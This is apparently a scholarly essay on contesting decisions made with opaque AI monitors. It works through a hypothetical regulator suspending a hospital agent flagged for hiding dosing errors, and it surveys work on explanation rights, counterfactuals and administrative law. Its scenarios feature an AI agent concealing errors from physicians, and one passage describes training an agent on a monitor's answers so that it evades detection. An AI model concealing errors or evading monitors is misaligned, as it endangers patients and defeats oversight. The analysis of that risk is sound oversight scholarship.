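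To test necessity, Vredenburgh considers whether evidence would do instead. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint alleging discrimination. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Given only a score, they wouldn't know what the employer thought it measured or whether it measured that well, so they wouldn't know they had anything to contest. The developer's 0.97 is much like Behm's "red", although a developer with its own engineers and lawyers is better placed to contest it than most job applicants are.

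Cost is the hardest test for a duty to give reasons. A detailed explanation of each decision would be expensive to produce and difficult to follow, but a simple one might leave out what mattered. Vredenburgh would require only the high-level rules and the main reasons for them, and would give people free expert help in using both. Her example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year to detect overpaid benefits, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

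A complex model could keep making the decisions while simpler rules explain them. This works well if the rules are the institution's own, such as the licence condition on reporting dosing errors, which people wrote and anyone can read. If the rules are the patterns the monitor follows, a simplified version of them will sometimes misdescribe the monitor, as Rudin argues. Vredenburgh accepts that some explanations will be only approximately true.

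The ambiguity matters because Vredenburgh's right rules out an opaque procedure when the stakes are high, the decision distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. A suspension is a serious harm, and the developer can learn how to comply with the licence but not how to avoid a false alarm. Whether her argument rules out the score-only monitor therefore depends on which of these the developer needs to know. A regulator respects the right if it treats the score as a reason to examine the log and then applies the licence condition. If it suspends every agent that scores above 0.95, the threshold has in effect become the rule, and nobody can tell developers how to stay below it.

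Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. Explanations help people advocate for themselves only if they are true and people can check them independently. They argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate in open-ended settings, where decision-makers, human or machine, have to discover the criteria as they go. They think legality, fairness or trust can still justify a full explanation in particular settings. The duty to report a corrected dosing error is a criterion the regulator fixed in advance, so citing it does little to reduce accuracy. Watching for forms of deception that nobody has yet described is much more open-ended, so their objection is stronger there.

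### Consideration and shared reasons

An official might suspend a developer's agent without thinking about the case, then send the developer a clear letter explaining the decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe the people they decide about *duties of consideration*. Some are epistemic, concerning what the decision-maker believes and on what basis, and others are practical, concerning what she does. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and when using an opaque system does so, that is a strong reason not to use it.

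In the hospital case, an epistemic duty might require the inspector to read the log before concluding that the agent hid something. A practical duty might require her to weigh how a suspension would affect patients who depend on the agent for refills. If she did neither, a statement of reasons written for the appeal would not repair the failure, because it would describe thinking that nobody had done. The argument therefore requires more before the decision than Vredenburgh's does, but it seems to require less of the mechanism, since an inspector can give a case full consideration after an opaque monitor has flagged it.

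In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), the philosopher Reuben Binns argues that when the operators of a system and the people it is used to judge disagree, the operators should be able to justify the system in terms that both can accept. The idea comes from John Rawls, who held that public reasons appeal to common sense, generally accepted beliefs and uncontroversial science, not to one group's religion or philosophy.

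Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls meant public reasons to settle basic constitutional questions, and that such reasons can't settle more detailed ones. Reasonable people disagree, for instance, about how many honest defendants a court should detain to avoid releasing one who will reoffend. A regulator choosing between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 faces the same sort of question. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may work better among people who share professional standards. Developers and health regulators probably agree that doctors must know about dosing errors, so they could settle many disputes about the licence this way, though perhaps not the threshold.

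An opaque monitor could pass Binns's test. A published error rate is a reason that people with different values can accept, provided researchers agree on how to measure it. If they disagree about whether a detector picks up lies or something that merely accompanies lying, the science is still controversial, and the regulator would need other reasons.

### A person who must answer for the score

Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a person or body that a forum can question and that may face consequences. If the regulator had bought its monitor from a private company, the inspector could testify at the appeal hearing that she relied on the score, and the vendor's lawyer could reply that the regulator chose the threshold and that the training data are a trade secret. Nobody at the hearing could explain why this log scored 0.97, and each could truthfully point to someone else's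 part in the decision.

Lazar therefore wants explanations to identify which people made which choices, and to trace their authority back to the public. Stone and Mittelstadt add that a vendor whose choices amount to policy has acquired power of its own. They accept that many established powers, such as an insurer's power to set premiums, don't need to be legitimated again when a company automates them. But when a new party gains influence over a decision, as Northpointe did over bail, somebody has to establish that it is entitled to it.

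Publishing the vendor's model would not necessarily solve the problem. Pamuk (2025) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that disclosure tends to give power to the experts who can interpret it. Officials often don't understand the systems they use, so they rely on outside experts, often from the company that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that scores a child's risk of maltreatment. It published information about the method and much of its data, and commissioned outside evaluations. The designers reported that the tool had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores, though staff had reduced their effect by distrusting the scores, and one critic argued that the tool discriminated against poor families. Pamuk objects that county officials never justified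 their goals and trade-offs in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

The regulator could avoid the scene at the hearing by making a named official responsible for the monitor and by buying only from vendors that agree to answer her questions. An inspectable model would help her answer for the monitor without the vendor. The Allegheny case suggests that an inspectable model would not be enough, since knowing how a tool works doesn't oblige anyone to defend the decision to use it.

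### Officials are opaque too

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued that demands for explainable AI involve a double standard. Nobody can directly observe an official's reasoning, and people who explain their own decisions often invent a plausible story afterwards. If society accepts human decisions despite this, it is hard to see why it should ask more of a machine.

Lazar replies that institutions explain a decision by saying what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they presented, and whether the person who decided had the authority to do so, not by reporting anyone's private thoughts. They can do the same for a decision that involved a monitor. Institutions also have good reason to make officials write down their grounds, because nobody can see into an official's mind, and that reason is just as good when part of the decision takes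 place inside a neural network.

Zerilli's argument does succeed against anyone who would ban opaque monitors while letting inspectors suspend agents on a hunch. In both cases, a consistent regulator would ask for a statement of grounds that others can check. It would no more need to inspect the network than to scan the inspector's brain. However, the inspector can answer follow-up questions about the case and lose her job if her answers are bad. If the monitor replaces her, the regulator has to make someone else answerable in the same way.

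### Whether explanation is the right tool

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation grounded in public reason, and a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure the good that people want from it. In the hospital case, a developer that wants its honest agent back might gain more from an independent second check than from a letter of explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg also think it arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. That criticism does not apply to Vredenburgh, whose right also covers opaque bureaucracies.

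Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. How rare they are depends on how the regulator works. When misconduct is uncommon, most alarms are false, so a regulator that suspended agents on alarms alone would make unjustified decisions every day. Independent reviewers could catch many of them without giving anyone an explanation, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg. But reviewers can only look for what they know about. If the hospital installed the nightly clean-up at the developer's request, the developer may be the only party that would think of the clean-up, and would have no reason to mention it unless the regulator said that the case depended on a deleted order.

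Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the explanations people could get would give them what they want. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she lacks a long loan history. That is a *difference-maker*, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way, and she can act on it. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history matters. A long history might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might only correlate with wealth.

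Taylor sees three obstacles to supplying all this. First, engineers may be unable to find which factors made the difference in a very complex model. Second, the model has no reasons of its own for treating a factor as important, so it cannot give any. Third, a right to such explanations would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers have ever faced.

The first obstacle is not always present, since the regulator found a difference-maker by restoring the order and scoring the log again. The second applies to the monitor but not to the regulator, which presumably had reasons for the licence condition and for its threshold. Taylor accepts that a system might reflect its operator's reasons, but objects that operators usually keep those hidden too. That is a reason to make operators disclose them, and she agrees that people could reasonably question a secretive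 company about its reasons if it became more open. The third obstacle depends on how much detail the right requires, and Vredenburgh's version requires less than the one Taylor criticises.

Taylor proposes that people judge automated systems by their outcomes instead, for example by whether the systems consistently favour the rich. She leaves open how well this would protect fairness and autonomy. Like the audits Krishnan recommends, this approach also cannot settle a single developer's case.

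### Justifying the system as a whole

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had focused on explanations for the people whom decisions affect. Pamuk wants to shift it towards explanations for the public. She lists five things officials could justify: the decision in one case, the rule or algorithm, the choice of what the system should optimise, the method and quality of its training, and its effects on society. She argues that officials should concentrate on the last three because they involve political choices and citizens can understand them without following the model's calculations.

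Her best example involves a simple algorithm rather than machine learning. When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams, the British government predicted pupils' grades partly from their schools' past results. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they had expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to earlier years'. The public could then connect those aims to the pupils who had suffered. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned. Officials were held to account without anyone having to explain an individual pupil's grade.

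Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it met his procedural standards, yet the public rightly thought it unfair. Lazar can answer that he also requires power to serve justified ends. The dispute is mainly about whether existing standards are enough to judge a new system, or whether citizens must work out new ones through politics.

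Another of Pamuk's examples shows what a system-level justification leaves out. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of those the tool identified. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence. Pamuk wants the government to say how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the tool, and how it weighed mistaken revocations against missed sympathisers. Those answers would let the public contest the policy, but they wouldn't help a student whose sarcastic post the tool had misread, because she still wouldn't know which post it was.

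Pamuk treats political accountability as a supplement to challenges in court. She distinguishes systems that simply apply existing law to individual cases from systems that create new winners and losers. Officials can defend the first kind by pointing to established norms, but the second kind needs a political defence. The hospital regulator does both. Choosing the monitor and setting its threshold are policy decisions that affect every developer, and the regulator should defend them in public. Suspending one agent for breaching its licence applies existing law, and a defence of the policy cannot show that this agent breached its licence.

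### Suspended companies and suspended users

Vredenburgh writes about individuals trying to carry out life plans, which companies don't have. A company's interest in self-advocacy must come from its employees, its owners and the patients who use its product. It also needs less help than a welfare claimant, because it can pay for its own experts. But like a citizen, it can't avoid the regulator, and the regulator can make the same mistakes about it. A company therefore seems to have a claim to reasons, but one more easily outweighed by other people's safety than an individual's claim is.

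Lazar's argument applies equally to both, because officials owe the public an account of how they use their power, whether over a company or a person. It also covers people who never receive a decision. If the regulator clears an agent that does hide errors, the patients the agent harms get no letter to question, but as members of the public they can still ask how the regulator decided to clear it.

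It is harder to say which standards a private laboratory must meet when, for example, its monitor flags a security researcher for planning a cyberattack and the laboratory closes her account. Lazar distinguishes governments, which act in the public's name, from companies in ordinary markets, which act only with the public's permission. Between them are companies that govern on the public's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright. These companies must meet much the same standards as a government. A company that only has the public's permission must be able to show that it has it, but may not have to meet the procedural standards.

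If the laboratory is choosing its customers and the researcher can easily get a similar model elsewhere, it is acting with the public's permission and owes her little. But if the law makes laboratories responsible for preventing attacks, or if they police misuse because no public body does, the laboratory is exercising governing power. This matters because a laboratory that could face penalties for a missed attack, but none for a wrongful suspension, would have an incentive to suspend too many users. Lazar describes the same incentive in copyright, where platforms avoid liability by promptly blocking material that may infringe, so they predictably block too much.

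The laboratory might reply that the researcher agreed to its terms. Lazar doubts that such consent settles much unless people have a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt share this doubt and add that people must also know what they are agreeing to. If one laboratory suspended the researcher, she might still have several other models to choose from. But if the laboratories shared their flags or bought the same monitor, a single false alarm could shut her out of all of them, and her claim to reasons would be much stronger.

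### What each argument requires

| Argument | Reasons for the rule | Reasons for the choice of monitor | Reasons for the single decision | Inspectable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity (Lazar) | Yes | Yes | Available when someone asks | Desirable where possible |
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Yes | Yes, in outline | Yes, by reference to the rule | Only if people can't otherwise learn how to comply |
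| Consideration (Grant and colleagues) | Not directly | If the monitor prevents proper consideration | Officials must have weighed the case | Sometimes a strong reason for one |
| Public reason (Binns) | Yes | Yes | If the parties dispute it | No |
| System-level justification (Pamuk) | Yes | Yes | Mainly a matter for the courts | No |

Nearly all these arguments require the regulator to defend its rule and its choice of monitor. A regulator with a score-only monitor can do both by publishing the licence conditions, the monitor's error rates, the threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. None of the arguments requires an inspectable model in every case. When they count against an opaque model, it is usually because nobody has supplied what the monitor left out. Buijsman likewise argues that the decision must be explainable, and thinks an opaque system can assist with it as long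 as the system does not largely replace human decision-making and leave people merely to check its outputs.

This solution works for the deleted order, because an inspector can find it in the log. It doesn't work for the lie that Hollinsworth and colleagues could detect only from a model's activations, because an inspector would find nothing in the transcript to cite. If the regulator suspended the flagged model, the probe's score would be the only reason specific to that model. Lazar and Pamuk could perhaps accept this if the public had openly approved a rule allowing suspension on such a score and knew how often the probe was wrong. Vredenburgh would find this harder to accept, because a developer whose honest model was flagged could know the rule and the error rate and still have nothing specific to answer.

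## What an affected party needs in order to challenge a verdict

A developer that knows the rule and the monitor's error rate can criticise the regulator's policy, but to get its own agent back, it has to show that something went wrong in its case. Huang and Grote argue that contestability depends on information, not only on explanations. For example, if the monitor was unusually uncertain about the developer's log, that is a reason to review the verdict, even though it doesn't explain the score.

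Evidence of a serious possibility of error may be enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest a decision is also enough for the review. In the hospital case, the nightly clean-up would justify a review, but the developer would need the software's records to get the decision overturned.

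### Who has to find the error

Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on the regulator and the monitor's makers when the regulator justifies using the monitor at all. Experts test the monitor, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that they tested it properly. Recourse assumes the decision is sound, so nobody has to look for an error. Someone who contests a decision, however, has to find the error herself. The people who made the decision may prefer that she doesn't, since an error could damage public trust in them or make them liable.

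The burden therefore falls on the party that knows least about how the decision was made. The regulator has the monitor, the copy of the log that the monitor scored, and the official who signed the order. Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automatic, but here the developer can also ask whether the official made an error. She may have taken the score of 0.97 to mean a 97 per cent chance of concealment, in which case the suspension could rest on a mistake even though the monitor worked perfectly.

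### Six ways the suspension could be wrong

Different errors could have led the regulator to suspend the agent wrongly, and what the developer needs to know depends on which one occurred.

| Error | In the hospital case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False input data | The hospital mixed up two agents' logs, and the 02:32 entry belongs to the other agent | The log that the monitor scored, next to the agent's own |
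| Missing context | The agent told the physician about the error at 02:20, through a messaging system the monitor doesn't read | The regulator's stated grounds and the hospital's message records |
| Bad proxy | The monitor gives higher scores to agents that work at night | An inspectable monitor, a second score for the same log with daytime hours, or separate false-alarm rates for night and day |
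| Rule wrongly applied | A pharmacist stopped the order, and the licence counts only doses that reach a patient as errors | The text of the rule and the regulator's account of why it covers these entries |
| Defensible rule that should not exist | The duty to report even corrected errors sends physicians so many notices that they miss serious ones | The reasons for the rule and a record of its effects |
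| Computing error | The monitor's output was 0.097, and the regulator's software stored 0.97 | A second run of the same monitor, or a second monitor |

False input data are the easiest to deal with, because the developer can check them against its own copy of the log. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She could spot the mistake at once if the bank showed her the figure. Being able to inspect the monitor would not be enough, since even a perfect checklist gives the wrong answer when applied to another agent's log.

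Missing context is harder to point out, because the affected party has to know which facts about its situation matter. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95 per cent of people, he has good grounds for thinking he is among the other 5 per cent. He can say so only if he knows that his diet led to the prediction. Likewise, the developer can see that the 02:20 message matters only if it knows the regulator's grounds.

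Of the six errors, a bad proxy gives an inspectable monitor its clearest advantage. Anyone reading a checklist could see a line that adds points for night work. With an opaque monitor, the developer has to guess that the hours matter and then find a way to test that. A misleading explanation would make this harder. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) warns that people who receive unfaithful explanations may attack factors that barely affected the output. If the monitor's three citations were unfaithful, the developer might base its whole appeal on the blood thinner when the hours had produced the score.

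Even someone who read the checklist would miss some bad proxies. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something else. A health system, for example, might use the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they are. If the vendor had trained the monitor on logs that physicians complained about, the monitor would have learned to predict complaints. Its track record would look good if the vendor also used complaints to decide which verdicts were right. To find this error, the developer would need to know how the vendor had labelled the training data.

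If the regulator has misapplied its own rule, it doesn't matter how the monitor works. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue more generally that showing why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than making the algorithm transparent does. Institutions often leave out this justification. *Record Sufficiency* reports a small check of 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts. Even on the more lenient of two readings, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

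A developer that objects to the rule itself usually needs a different forum, because an appeal body applies the licence conditions and does not rewrite them. The developer also needs evidence about many hospitals, not just one night. A computing error takes the least understanding to challenge. If a second run of the same monitor on the same log gives 0.097, the developer can win without anyone knowing why the software stored the wrong number.

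### Explaining a score by changing the inputs

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to explain individual decisions without describing the model's internal workings. They intended these *counterfactual explanations* to help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones in future. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

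A program finds the change by searching for it. Let x be the applicant's real data, f the model and y′ the output she wanted. The program leaves the model as it is and looks for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The part with λ is large if the altered data still give the wrong output, and d is large if they are far from the real data. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

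d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This measure divides the absolute change in each feature k by MADₖ, the feature's median absolute deviation, and adds up the results. MADₖ measures how far people typically are from the feature's median, so a given change counts for less if the feature varies a lot between people. Using absolute changes instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

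They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance test score. For one black student, with a previous grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28, the network predicted −0.77, where 0 is average. The method searched for the smallest change to the student's data that would bring the prediction to 0. The data recorded race as one of two values, so they ran the search once with each and kept the result that changed the student's data less. It showed that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the test. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and they found it without interpreting any of the network's 941 weights.

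The result depends on how the program measures distance. When it used squared changes and didn't adjust for how much each feature varies, it still changed the student's race, but it left the test score at about 29 and raised the grade average to 5.3, above the usual American maximum of 4. If a counterfactual changes race, then race affected the output, but race may still have mattered even if the counterfactual leaves it alone, because there are other ways to change the output.

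The regulator's test of putting the missing order back into the summary also produces a counterfactual, which is that the score would have been 0.2 with the order restored. That could be true even if the log belonged to another agent, the physician already knew about the error, or the licence did not require a report. Counterfactuals vary only what the monitor reads, so they can't reveal a message it never read, and they don't test the rule. They reveal a false input only if the program happens to pick that input. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people could use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, but as Huang and Grote point out, the bank could just show Aisha her record.

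Even for bad proxies, one counterfactual may not be enough. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have got her an interview, without mentioning that being white would have too. Changing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination, because a model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With n suspect features that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

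### Letting the affected party ask

Huang and Grote propose that affected parties choose the changes themselves and test several of them on the model. This would prevent the decision-maker from picking the most harmless explanation and let people use what they know about their own circumstances. The developer might ask for the score with the order restored, then with the same events in the afternoon, and then with both changes. If moving the events to the afternoon lowered the score to 0.3, the developer would have strong grounds for a review.

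The number of queries has to be limited, because someone who makes enough of them can reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. People therefore need to choose their queries well, but they may not know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about her own habits but not which of them could cause headaches. They want case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to help people choose their queries, and they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap substitute for this support.

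An AI company needs less help than a job applicant, but letting it query the monitor is riskier. Huang and Grote worry that people who understand a model will change whatever lowers their score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. An AI company could do this systematically by using the monitor's answers to train an agent that hides errors in ways the monitor misses. The regulator could reduce this risk by allowing only a few queries, all about the disputed log.

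### Why explanations are not enough to reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation tools cannot show that the contested decision was wrong, even if people's intuitions about the case are correct. Suppose a search for counterfactuals finds a log almost identical to the developer's that scores 0.94, just under the threshold of 0.95. If the two logs are so similar that they deserve the same verdict, the monitor must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake may have been failing to flag the second log. The developer has shown only that the monitor misjudged one of two similar logs, and most models make errors of this kind.

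A similar result holds for Anchors, a tool that looks for conditions that are enough to keep a decision the same. With LIME, people can show at most that some probability near the disputed case is inaccurate, and that may not have affected any decision. These results also assume that people are right about which cases deserve the same treatment, and often they aren't. For example, a bank can have a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

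Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the regulator trains 100 monitors by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting numbers, and 70 flag the disputed log while 30 clear it. If the log warrants a flag, 30 monitors are wrong, and if it doesn't, 70 are, so a monitor picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this log. The same applies to the regulator's own monitor unless the regulator has a reason to think it is better than the others.

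The calculation concerns what the contents of the log warrant, so it doesn't mean that there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent was honest. A log can contain good grounds for suspecting an honest agent. The result seems a good reason for a review, and for lifting the suspension if the regulator has no other evidence, but a weak reason for ignoring three entries that an inspector has read and confirmed.

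An affected party can also challenge a verdict by showing that an input was false and that correcting it changes the result. If the developer proves that the 02:32 entry belongs to another agent, and the corrected log scores 0.2, the regulator has to either accept the new verdict or question the reliability of the monitor it used to justify the suspension.

The last is evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases an ideal predictor's expected number of mistakes. Real monitors are not ideal, and the regulator's monitor has probably never received messages from the hospital's other systems as input. The developer would therefore have to persuade a person that the 02:20 message changes the case.

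A regulator could provide all of this even if nobody can read its monitor. It would need to train additional monitors, show the developer the scored log, answer a few queries and accept new evidence. However, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that decision-makers want to follow their own principles and will reverse a decision once they see that it violates those principles. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict, as often happens when a regulator has publicly suspended a product.

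### Proposing a different rule

In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer proposed a framework for people who object to how a system decides in general. As Buijsman describes it, an affected party can propose an alternative *decision boundary*, the line between the cases a system accepts and those it rejects, and test it against the system's own. For example, the developer might propose that the regulator ignore any error that an agent corrects within 20 minutes and before the patient receives a dose, and then try to show that this rule gives better results overall.

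Freiesleben and colleagues find the framework hard to apply because it requires a complete logical statement of the norms behind a decision and a ranking of arguments by strength. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque model's boundary lies, so it is hard to say how the alternative differs from it. The developer may be able to point to a rule that clears its agent, but that alone is no reason to adopt the rule. Buijsman thinks the regulator also needs to know what the existing model got wrong, so that it can avoid the same mistake.

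The regulator could partly solve this problem by running both rules on past logs. Suppose the rules disagree about 60 logs, and investigators have established that the developer's rule was right about 45. That is a good reason to prefer the developer's rule, even if nobody can describe the monitor's boundary. Buijsman's objection still holds for new kinds of cases, because the 60 logs don't show why the monitor failed or where it will fail next. The regulator also can't make this comparison if investigators can't establish which rule was right, and they often can't when the question is whether a model lied.

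His objection is weaker if the developer is challenging the licence condition, because the condition's boundary is written down. Buijsman himself thinks that people can correct false data and missing information without an explanation of the model, but that they need reasons in order to challenge the reasoning behind a decision. Whether the monitor must give those reasons depends on how much of the decision the regulator has left to it.

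### Challenging a clearance

Suppose the monitor gave the agent's logs a score of 0.03 every day for three months, and the regulator renewed the agent's licence. The agent had been hiding dosing errors throughout, and one of them put a patient in hospital. She wants to challenge the renewal, but the monitor never raised an alarm that anyone could explain. Huang and Grote define contestability for individuals who receive an unfavourable decision about themselves. This excludes the patient because the renewal was not a decision about her, and the developer has no reason to challenge a decision in its favour.

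She may not even know that a monitor was involved. An alarm from the monitor alerts the developer to a problem and gives it a motive to investigate, but a clearance doesn't do this for the patient. The regulator also loses out, because a patient's complaint may be its only signal of errors the monitor missed. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes challenges from people harmed by decisions as "fire alarms" that provide the feedback needed to correct algorithmic systems.

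The regulator can defend the clearance by citing how rarely cleared sessions are bad. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity cleared 989,020 sessions, of which only 10 were bad, or about one in 99,000. But that rate is an average over all cleared sessions, and it is a poor guide to the patient's session once she can show that she received a double dose and that the summary sent to her physician left it out. Showing her injury alone would not be enough, since an agent can make a harmful mistake without hiding anything.

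Writing reasons for 989,020 clearances would be impractical, but the regulator could give reasons for renewing the licence. These would include what the monitor reads, how often it misses concealment, and whether anyone had checked a sample of low-scoring logs by hand. *Record Sufficiency* argues that the record of a decision should also state what the resulting status does not establish and what must stay true for the status to remain valid. Otherwise people may take "released" to mean "cleared for any use". With such a record, the patient could challenge the clearance without knowing how the monitor works. If the regulator had tested the agent only on refills and a dose adjustment had injured her, she could argue that the clearance never covered her treatment. If the developer had since replaced the underlying model, she could argue that the clearance had lapsed.

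Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for favourable decisions as well. For a clearance, such an explanation might be that the score would have passed 0.95 if the agent had removed two more orders from its summaries. That would show the patient how much an agent can conceal without being flagged, but it would also show a developer that wanted to hide errors. It would be safer for the regulator to take an honest log, remove a dosing error from the summary and score it again. If the score stays at 0.03, the monitor cannot detect this sort of concealment, and every clearance that relied on it is in doubt.

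A patient's ability to challenge a verdict depends on what the hospital and the developer have kept. A monitor that reads transcripts can rescore an old log if someone saved it. A probe needs the agent's activations, and if nobody saved those, someone must run the same text through the same version of the model to recover them. A regulator that clears agents based on a probe would therefore have to make developers keep every cleared version for as long as patients can still bring a complaint.

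## What courts and regulators have required of automated verdicts

If the regulator will not lift the suspension, the developer can challenge it in court. Much of the law a judge would apply is older than AI. Administrative law, which governs public bodies, has long dealt with officials who use their power without giving reasons. More recently, courts have drawn on data protection law, which gives people rights over how organisations use information about them.

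### What reasons are for

Alexander Vavilov was born in 1994 to a couple living in Toronto under assumed names. He didn't know that they were Russian spies. Canada issued him a certificate of citizenship in 2013, three years after his parents were arrested in the United States, but cancelled it in 2014. Anyone born in Canada is normally a citizen, except the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The citizenship registrar decided that the spies were employees of a foreign government. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this reading of the exception was unreasonable, because the exception did not cover the children of people without diplomatic privileges and immunities.

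They also set out what reasons are for. Reasons show the people affected that the official considered their arguments, and they protect against arbitrary decisions. They tell a reviewing court how the official reached the result. Having to write them makes officials examine their own thinking more carefully. If a regulator suspends every agent scoring above 0.95 and drafts the letter explaining why afterwards, writing it does little to make officials think more carefully about the decision.

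The Supreme Court of Canada held that where the law requires reasons, the official must use them to justify the decision to the people it applies to, even if the outcome is justifiable on other grounds. If the reasons have a fundamental gap, a court should not normally fill it with reasons of its own. An official also cannot give someone inadequate reasons and then defend the decision with internal records that the person never saw. Suppose the regulator cited only the score of 0.97 in its letter and kept an inspector's notes on the three log entries in its files. A Canadian court would not normally uphold the suspension on the basis of those notes, even if they proved that the agent had deleted the order.

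Fairness usually requires an administrative body to give reasons when its decision seriously affects someone or when there is a right of appeal, but it does not require them for every decision. The reasons need not be perfect, and judges read them together with the evidence, published policies and the body's past decisions. A challenger has to show a serious flaw. A one-page letter citing the log entries and the licence condition could therefore be adequate.

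*Vavilov* requires a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. It does not require officials to use inspectable tools, but a score alone might leave a gap in that chain. When misconduct is rare, most alarms are false, so a regulator whose only evidence was an alarm would have trouble explaining why it concluded that a particular agent had concealed anything.

Mondaq's *Don't just do it, justify it* points out that the court also expects reasons to show that the official considered how harsh the consequences would be. A concealment score contains no information about patients who would lose their refills, so somebody has to weigh that harm separately. In *Mason*, a later case, the court rejected an official's reading of the law because it conflicted with the international ban on returning refugees to danger, even though nobody had raised that ban with the decision-maker.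 Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* sees a tension between this result and the idea that officials should respond to the arguments people make to them. The result would help a developer that learned the regulator's grounds too late to raise the right objection.

### Grounds the agency relied on at the time

American federal courts apply a similar rule, which comes from a dispute over shares. In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganisation. While the SEC was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which under the last plan would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it ruled that the managers must surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4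 per cent interest, while other holders could exchange theirs for stock in the new company. It said it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. The SEC had based its order on a principle it attributed to earlier court decisions, but the majority found that courts had laid down no such principle. The SEC also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a stricter rule for managers. The majority accepted that the SEC might have had the power to make such a rule, but sent the case back because the agency had not relied on that experience when it issued the order.

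The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time explaining that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have the opportunity and a motive to influence its timing and the share price. When the case returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them.

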